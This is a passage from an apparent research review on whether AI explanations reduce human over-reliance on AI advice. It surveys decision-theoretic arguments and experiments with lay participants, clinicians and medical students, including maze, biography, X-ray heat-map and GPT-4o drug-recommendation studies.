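Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong, and that a convincing explanation accompanies 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3. The operator then sees 78 convincing explanations, 72 of them with right outputs, and 22 unconvincing ones, 8 of them with right outputs. If she accepts the convincing cases and rejects the others, she accepts 6 of the 20 wrong outputs, which is 30% over-reliance, and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, which is 10% under-reliance.

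Now suppose the system explains every output equally fluently, so that 90% of the wrong outputs also come with a convincing explanation. An operator who follows the same policy accepts 18 of the 20 wrong outputs. She may feel better informed than someone who sees no explanations, but because the ratio is 1, she has learned nothing about which outputs are wrong.

If a convincing explanation is a reason to be more confident in an AI's output, the lack of one must be a reason to be less confident. Good explanations must therefore sometimes lower an operator's confidence, and an operator who finds every explanation reassuring is misreading them.

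The more accurate a system is, the stronger the evidence of error an explanation must give before the operator should reject an output. Suppose the outputs are yes-or-no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the operator should reject an output when she thinks it is less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose also that an odd explanation appears ten times as often with wrong outputs as with right ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, seeing that explanation lowers the probability that the output is right to about 29%, so she should reject it. If the system is right 95% of the time, the probability falls only to about 66%, so she should still accept the output if she has to decide immediately. But the chance of error has risen from 5% to about 34%, so a check that was not worth making before may now be well worth it.

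### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's output. They think most explanations fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer, which does little to help a person check whether the answer is right.

One of Fok and Weld's examples is a maze in which the AI claims that a way out exists and highlights the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace a highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The person can see the maze's walls for themselves, so they have evidence that does not depend on the AI's word.

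Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, an AI might say that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlight a sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia. A person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. An AI might also say that a film review is positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person cannot catch this error by reading only the highlighted text. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, and an operator who notices the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

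Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, and checked each for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Their table has 29 entries, some for different tasks in the same study. In 24 entries, the explanations did not allow verification. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. All five entries with explanations that allowed verification showed complementary performance.

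Five is a small number, and Fok and Weld judged what counted as verifiable after the studies had reported their results. Complementary performance is also a measure of accuracy, which can rise even when over-reliance rises. Still, the theory can explain many null results and makes definite predictions. For example, if an AI names the nearest of three exits from a maze and draws only one path, Fok and Weld expect no benefit, because the person still has to search for shorter paths to the other exits. They do expect a benefit if the AI draws the shortest path to each exit.

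The theory gives little reason to expect that less opacity will reduce over-reliance in much of the work regulators care about. Whether someone will reoffend or a husband will attack depends partly on chance and on events that haven't happened yet. An officer can check the entries on a form and catch a score that is wrong because an entry is wrong, but no list of reasons will let the officer verify that the risk really is low.

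Fok and Weld also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong output over-reliance. Two identical loan applications may receive identical advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has not made a mistake when the system fails.

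This is a fair point about blame, and it is consistent with the arithmetic of checking. It is a weaker objection to measuring how many wrong outputs people accept. An experimenter can give two groups the same cases, with explanations for only one group, and compare how often each accepts wrong outputs without blaming anyone for accepting a particular one.

### The most an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that sounds paradoxical. An ideal reasoner who has the full case and the AI's output gains nothing from an explanation. If *R* stands for the best expected performance with a given set of information, then

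*R*(case, output, explanation) = *R*(case, output).

A computer generates the explanation from the case and the output, so the explanation cannot contain any information about the world that is not already in them. For an ideal reasoner, every explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it should not change the reasoner's beliefs. If the reasoner can see everything the model used, the output adds no information either.

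People are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation can still help them by pointing out something they overlooked in the case. It can improve their performance by at most the gap between how well an ideal reasoner would do with the full case and how well it would do knowing only the base rates. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating this gap before building anything. The next step is to record people's decisions without explanations and see how much of the gap they have already closed. An experiment to measure what the explanations add is worth running only after both steps.

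They illustrate the ceiling with a choice about whether to order a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it is needless, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using the full case raised the score by about 0.12 over using base rates alone, an improvement of roughly a quarter. On their own, the explanations they tested carried much less information than the full case, so a doctor would still have to get most of it from the case itself.

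Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations added little to what people learned from reading the reviews themselves, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result.

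In the hotel experiment, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights cannot reveal the AI's reasons, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with reasons. An earlier reanalysis of the same experiment, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that the AI was consistently better than the participants at spotting fakes, and that people who saw random highlights accepted its advice more often than people who saw the advice alone. This may explain the gain, because anything that makes people agree more often with a much more accurate AI will raise their accuracy.

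The 2024 paper separates two ways of losing accuracy: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases. For example, an operator and an AI might disagree in ten cases, with the AI right in six and the operator right in four. If the operator follows the AI six times, her overall level of reliance is appropriate. But if the AI is right in only three of those six, she makes only four correct decisions out of ten.

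In an experiment on questions from a law-school entrance test, Guo and colleagues found that participants lost performance mainly because they chose the wrong cases in which to follow the AI. They also followed it more often than an ideal reasoner would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little. Participants needed help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and explanations had not significantly improved their ability to do so.

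This seems to support Fok and Weld, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman explicitly disagree, arguing that an explanation need not allow verification if it leads people to make better use of what they know. For example, a statement that a system is often wrong doesn't let a doctor verify any single output, but it may prompt her to pay more attention to the patient.

Both accounts describe changes to terms in the formula for checking, so they are more similar than they look. Verifiable explanations make a check easier or more likely to find an error. A statement about accuracy affects how accurate the operator thinks the system is, and if her estimate was too high, she will start making checks she used to skip. The kind of documentation that the EU's Article 13 requires could work this way if operators read it.

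All such calculations give a best case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that people may misinterpret an AI's advice or give it the wrong weight, so the actual benefit can be much smaller. The theory can also guide design. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes judging a piece of information by what it reveals about the true answer, not only by what it reveals about the AI's prediction.

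### The dispute over post hoc explanations in medicine

A strong criticism of explanation requirements in medicine concerns the premise that explanations differ between right and wrong outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) note in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that many FDA-cleared AI devices use models that nobody can interpret. Requiring explanations from these devices means, in practice, requiring post hoc ones.

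A post hoc rationale may have no causal connection with the output. In a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), Babic and colleagues call the apparent advantage of such rationales "fool's gold". According to a summary by the trade publication HealthExec, they worry that explanations will give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better. They also doubt that explanation algorithms are robust enough to give similar explanations for similar patients.

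A doctor who wrongly thinks she understands an AI system may be worse off than one who knows she doesn't, because she trusts the system more but is no better at catching its errors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians may place unwarranted confidence in models that emphasise explainability, and then seem less able to identify and correct major errors. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that doctors may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. If an explanation lists a drug as a factor in a predicted death, the drug may only be a sign of how ill the patient already was.

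Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that the standard is too strict. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and we still rely on them. A post hoc explanation can still improve a doctor's practical understanding of what a system does and help her justify a decision. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when heat maps accompanied the AI's output. The three accept that such maps cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious correlation, and they don't claim to solve the problem of opaque models.

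Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it allows verification. A heat map that draws a radiologist's attention to a real lesion is useful even if the model relied on something else. The comparison with human experts supports this view less well, because a colleague who gives a poor reason can answer questions about it, and a doctor who has worked with her for years knows when to discount what she says.

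Babic and colleagues' objection does not apply to inherently interpretable models, which need no post hoc rationale. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of later work by Babic and Glenn Cohen, Price (2025) would insist on interpretable models where procedural justice is at stake, as when a lender refuses credit. For many medical systems, he might accept less understanding in return for better performance. This division is reasonable if opaque models perform better.

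### Military teams and trained judgment

Wood's view that explainability mainly helps engineers is based partly on the conditions of combat. When a soldier oversees a weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, and a full one may require more time and technical knowledge than the soldier has.

He also fears that explanations could make matters worse by creating a false sense of safety. Commanders may believe that anyone with general training can operate an explainable system, or that a soldier trained on one system can switch to a similar one. Armies could then treat explainability as a "check box" for clearing a weapon for use, and neglect the long training that would let a soldier anticipate the weapon's mistakes.

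Wood models good practice on a dog handler. A combat dog is opaque, but its handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has found food he shouldn't eat. A written guide to the six would not help a stranger much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. In the formula for checking, a handler who knows the dog can use a different value of *p* for each situation. The participants in the law-test experiment lacked these separate values.

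Wood supports his argument with the case of the USS Vincennes. In 1988, the American cruiser's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and thinks an explainable system would not have prevented the disaster. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one case how often explanations would help. His claim that explainability makes soldiers and commanders complacent is a prediction, and he offers no experiment to test it.

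Defenders of transparency in weapons have a legal argument that doesn't depend on over-reliance. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that the law of armed conflict requires armies to foresee what their weapons will do and to explain afterwards what they did. Fully opaque AI hinders both, so using it could be illegal. They urge states to make systems interpretable during development and to weigh interpretability against performance. Wood would agree about development, but he thinks soldiers can get foresight from extensive testing and long familiarity, without knowing why the system behaves as it does. An army could test that claim by asking handlers to predict an opaque system's behaviour in conditions they had not trained in.

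Wood and Rebera go further and argue that practical judgment, good character and trained intuition can serve many of the purposes that others expect explanations to serve. In their example, opaque security software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A staff member reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action, without needing to know why the software flagged the person. They also think that experienced people notice morally important features of a situation that no rule-book lists. For example, a system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason not to attack him.

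The footage example shows that verification doesn't always need an explanation. But it assumes that someone checks, and Skitka's students mostly didn't. Wood and Rebera describe judgment as a finite resource and acknowledge that automation bias can leave a person psychologically unable to intervene. They also hold that many of the qualities they want to train can't be quantified, but an army that took their advice would still need to find out whether its trained operators accepted fewer wrong outputs.

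## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

In theory, explanations should reduce over-reliance in some conditions but not in others. Researchers have tested this mostly in online experiments with people with no special training in the task. Each participant makes a series of judgments with advice from an AI system, some of which is wrong. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the advice either alone or with an explanation.

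*On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design, in which participants judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. They answer alone first, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. One group also sees an explanation that highlights the words that most influenced the AI. Paid online workers wrote the fake reviews for an earlier dataset, so the researchers know which reviews are fake and can count how often someone switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. In a small pre-test, explanations tended to make these switches more common.

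Random assignment makes the participants who see explanations and those who don't similar on average in skill, patience and attitude to computers. If one group then accepts clearly more wrong advice, the explanations are the likely cause. Workplace records rarely allow this inference, because an office that buys an explainable system may also train its staff better. But randomisation supports conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If participants who trust the AI more also accept more wrong advice, trust may not be the reason. The result for explanations may also hold only for the task, AI and style of explanation tested.

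### Explanations that made people agree more

In early experiments, participants became more accurate when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in each case the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and AI together. In one experiment on fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time. People may therefore have improved only because they deferred to the AI more often.

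Bansal and colleagues removed this ambiguity by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that always agreeing with it would no longer raise their accuracy. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered multiple-choice questions from the US law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the test questions. Some explanations came from the AI and some from human experts.

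On all three tasks, participants working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over the confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarising the experiment, note that even explanations written by people appeared to make participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

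A pilot study with three groups of 50 people suggested a possible remedy. Highlighting the words supporting both the positive and negative verdicts raised acceptance of wrong answers less than highlighting only the words supporting the AI's verdict. But people who saw both sets of highlights were less accurate overall than people who saw one set. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive version that explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. It didn't significantly improve accuracy, though there were some signs that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

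### A model that people could follow

Highlighted words show only a small part of how a model works, so a fully visible model might protect people better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds the results.

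The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model, each with a different combination of features (either two, bathrooms and floor area, or eight) and weights (either shown or hidden). The fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between them had to come from how the model was presented.

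Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be, which tested how well they understood the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so by this measure the model was less opaque to them. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who saw weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave nearly the same results.

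Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came to suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted participants from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price before they saw the model. Those who were then shown the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who had seen the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a notice pointing out unusual apartments, and for them, seeing the weights made essentially no difference to how well they corrected mistakes.

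In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and pricing the apartments. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

This is a serious problem for the idea that an inherently interpretable model protects its operators. The weights described the computation exactly, and many participants understood them, but displaying them made a large error harder to notice. A short notice about the case helped more. The FDA's advice that software should flag missing or unusual patient data is closer to that notice than to displaying the weights.

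### Better results without better protection

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) used principles of cognitive psychology to design several kinds of explanation, then tested them on a strategy game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias on either task and sometimes increased it. They shortened the time people needed and often raised accuracy, but didn't change how demanding people found the work. An employer might reasonably want such explanations for speed and accuracy, but not as a safeguard against wrong outputs.

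*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated the reasons for such mixed results. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received advice from an AI, and 102 also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome.

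Participants who were given explanations found the AI more transparent. Among people who rated the AI as equally competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer correct answers for wrong ones (a standardised coefficient of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and responsible, and both ratings were associated with giving up more correct answers. These indirect paths added up to +0.428, which outweighed the direct one and made the total association +0.173.

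The design doesn't establish that explanations caused people to shift their responsibility to the AI, because only the explanations were randomly assigned. Someone who likes AI in general may both rate it as clear, competent and responsible and accept its advice. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so those who had accepted a lot of advice may have called the AI competent to justify having done so.

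The randomised comparison gave a less dramatic result. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up correct answers was 0.105, which by the usual calculation is not statistically significant with 200 people. Across both groups, participants gave up an average of 0.995 correct answers because of the AI and corrected 0.600 wrong ones. The AI's advice therefore left them with slightly fewer correct answers overall, whatever effect the explanations had.

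Explanations can also make people rely on an AI less. In an experiment on predicting people's occupations, Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting gendered words led participants to override the AI more often, but the overrides were no more accurate. The explanations had apparently given participants a reason to distrust the AI. Suspected gender bias may well be a good reason to distrust a system in general, but it didn't help participants identify which outputs were wrong. A higher override rate is therefore not enough to show that oversight is working.

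### Mazes, where an explanation can expose the error

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, published in 2023, are the best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. The researchers had argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so they built a task in which checking could be much easier than finding the answer. The five studies had 731 participants in total.

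Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. The exit the AI suggested was right 80% of the time. Someone who chose at random would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time. In the explanation group, participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

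The first study had 340 participants. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighted paths made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on hard ones. Later studies varied how easy the explanation was to read and how much a correct answer paid. In the table, a positive number means more over-reliance in the first condition than in the second.

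| Comparison | Maze | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer only vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer only vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
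| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Answer only vs highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. Their sign, and whether the interval includes zero, matter more than their size.

In the second study, 170 new participants received the path in words, such as "left, up, right", instead of as a line on the maze. The information was the same, but people given the words accepted more wrong answers than people given the line, and did no better than people given no explanation. A supplier could satisfy a rule that requires certain information by providing either version, even though only the line led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

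In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's errors even more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. For 15 others, the path turned blue after the wall, and their average over-reliance was 0%. This suggests that people rarely accept an answer they know to be wrong. But blue appeared only when the AI had made a mistake, and an AI that could detect its own mistakes so reliably would not need to suggest the wrong exit.

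The fourth study paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and participants relied less on wrong answers when the pay was higher. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between a higher reward without an explanation and a lower reward with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one (95% interval 5.2 to 28.7), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one (9.5 to 27.8). People seem to value explanations more when the explanations save them more work.

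The five studies show that over-reliance isn't a fixed habit, at least on tasks like these. They are less informative about the explanations that real systems produce, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect ones. All the wrong answers, and only those, came with a path through a wall. The studies therefore tested whether people would look at the evidence and act on it when it was certain to reveal the error.

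### Decisions that effort cannot settle

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied explanations for decisions that are hard because two answers both look plausible. Thinking for longer may not settle which answer is right. A longer maze is also harder, but anyone with enough patience can still solve it.

The 200 participants read short biographies from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, a professor, a physician, a surgeon or a psychologist. All of them saw an AI's suggestion, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The analysis covered 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Participants saw five of these with the AI's suggestion, mixed in with 14 others on which the AI was right.

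To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked at how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

If everyone gives the same answer, the difficulty is 0. If answers are spread evenly over the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. A biography on which 60% of people agree has a difficulty of 0.5. The 14 biographies ranged in difficulty from 0.10 to 0.66.

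On the easy biographies, explanations reduced over-reliance. The estimated odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 2.99 times as high without explanations as with them (95% interval 1.30 to 6.83). This advantage shrank as the decisions became harder (interaction odds ratio 0.11, interval 0.02 to 0.64). On the hardest biographies, people with explanations accepted more wrong suggestions than people without them.

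The evidence that explanations do harm in hard cases is weak, though. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and measured how much more often people chose the AI's wrong answer when they saw its suggestion than when they worked alone. Seeing the suggestion made people more likely to choose the wrong answer in every group, even the easy one, but the increase did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations. The overall trend with difficulty is therefore better supported than any claim about one group of cases.

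Explanations helped on hard mazes and on easy biographies, an apparent conflict that Fok and Weld's account of verification resolves. A line through a wall exposes an error even in a large maze, but a highlight on the word "research" is useful only to a reader who already has a good idea whether the biography describes a professor or a physician.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations when people supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. That would be worthwhile, because people accept some wrong suggestions even on easy cases. But the proposal doesn't cover hard predictions, such as how much danger a violent husband poses to his wife.

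### Making people think before they accept

If people don't use the evidence in front of them, a designer can add interface features meant to prompt analytical thinking, such as a delay before the user can see the AI's explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these features, called cognitive forcing functions, on a task of assessing the nutrition in meals. Participants accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations with cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown an explanation.

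The first drawback was that people disliked it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by asking customers what they prefer could therefore end up with the version that protects them least.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing also made participants less willing to accept correct recommendations. Part of its protection against wrong outputs may therefore come from a general reluctance to accept any recommendation.

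People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire. An employer who adds a forced delay may therefore help the more reflective staff a good deal but the others much less.

The third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, points to the same conclusion. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned to estimate first or later.

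Another approach is to change the explanation according to how much the user currently trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026, first published in 2025) asked lay people 30 two-choice science questions. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 participants. Another experiment used the same method with doctors.

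Participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's advice when trust was low, and a counter-explanation, with reasons why the advice might be wrong, when trust was high. The largest improvements across the two tasks were a 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance (both over-reliance and under-reliance) and a 20% increase in accuracy. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance.

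This puts the finding of Bansal and colleagues to practical use. If a supporting explanation makes people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not the AI is right, it makes sense to show one to people who agree too rarely and withhold it from people who agree too often. A law that required the same explanation with every output would rule this out, unless it also allowed counter-arguments.

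The method would be difficult to use at work. It depends on knowing how much a person trusts the system at each moment, and participants had to report this after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough. Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which operators often can't do at work.

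### Small stakes, long sessions and frequent errors

Crowd workers have little reason to check an answer carefully. In the biography experiment by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, participants received £2.00 plus a penny for each correct answer, and earned £2.21 on average. The effect of the 50-cent bonus on the maze solvers suggests that such low rewards could increase over-reliance. Higher stakes at work might therefore make operators more careful, but only if mistakes affect them personally.

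The length of the experiments might also matter. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, each participant judged 50 reviews, and people may get careless after the first few dozen. For *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to classify 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In each block of five biographies, one of the AI's suggestions was wrong.

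Overall, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block (standard error 0.5), or roughly 13 points from the first block to the tenth. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. Spreading the work over short sessions did not lower over-reliance. It fell slightly over time only in the group with short sessions and no explanations, and with only 47 people in four groups, that could easily be noise. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so several short sessions may have been as tiresome as a long one. The experiment does not establish whether long sessions cause over-reliance or people come to trust an AI as they get used to it.

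A more basic limit is that researchers set how often the AI is wrong. The model in the car-price experiment was 98% accurate on ordinary test data, but Matschak and colleagues altered some of the inputs so that it gave wrong advice half the time. Schemmer and colleagues also chose their hotel reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Researchers have a good practical reason to do this, since at an error rate of 2% a participant would have to judge about 300 cars to see six errors.

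Still, people who get bad advice half the time have good reason to become suspicious, and Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that frequent errors may have lowered trust and reliance in their experiment. An operator who sees one error a month may stop looking for them. People at work might therefore accept a larger share of wrong outputs than people in the laboratory, and it's hard to say whether explanations would then make more or less difference.

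Researchers also tend to choose errors that participants have some chance of noticing. Matschak and colleagues altered their data to produce clear mistakes, and Zhang, Buchner and colleagues kept only biographies on which most volunteers in a preliminary study had disagreed with the AI. Choosing such errors makes it easier to tell whether the AI influenced participants or they simply agreed with it. It also excludes errors that look right to almost everyone, which people would need a safeguard to catch.

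Most of these tasks need no expertise, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people quickly. But operators may need expertise to see that an explanation is wrong. A radiologist may easily read a scan that a crowd worker can only guess at. The radiologist could also see exactly where the AI went wrong from a highlight that means nothing to the crowd worker.

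## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors should be better than crowd workers at noticing when an AI's explanation makes no medical sense. The FDA relies on this ability in its fourth criterion, which is meant to let clinicians judge a recommendation by reviewing its basis. Researchers have tested whether trained people catch more errors this way, using much the same study designs as with lay people.

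### Heat maps that pointed outside the lungs

In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

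Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-ray.

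Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Heat map shown | Change from 73.0%, in points (95% interval) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | about 76% |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | about 77% |
| Biased | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | about 62% |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | about 64% |

When the model was biased, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

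The result is discouraging because the heat maps showed what was wrong with the model. On one X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a person's age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. They presumably knew that pneumonia is a lung disease, so they had both an explanation that exposed the flaw and the knowledge to recognize it.

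Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand the explanation itself as well as what it communicates. A doctor who isn't sure what the colours mean may dismiss highlighting over the spine as clutter. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the clinicians misread the maps, ignored them, or saw the problem and deferred to the model anyway.

The experiment tests the general idea behind the fourth criterion, but not on software that the criterion exempts, because a program that analyses X-rays counts as a device whether or not it meets that criterion. Exempt software can give its reasons in words, which a doctor might find easier to review than a patch of colour.

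### Written reasons for 257 medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how written AI explanations affected 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank of 817 used in medical education and licensing exams, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Every question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of them correct. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly. The students scored 61.7% on a warm-up test, so most of them had good reason to consider the advice.

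For each question, a student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the advice, and then divided the points again. One patient was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and high blood fats. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate a 30% chance. According to its explanation, which compared the man's test results with the recommended levels, patients at very high risk should get a statin such as atorvastatin first. A student who knew the guidelines could have checked that argument.

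The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four groups of 64 or 65 students. Half the students saw explanations and half did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Khanna and colleagues paid students under a rule that rewards reporting probabilities honestly, and better answers also increased a donation to patients with the nerve disease ALS.

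"Accuracy" in this experiment means the students' average probability for the correct drug after seeing the advice, not the share of questions they got right.

| Form of the advice | Advice right: without → with explanation | Advice wrong: without → with explanation | Net effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms together | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% | +3.3 |
| One drug | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% | +4.0 |
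| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% | +2.6 |

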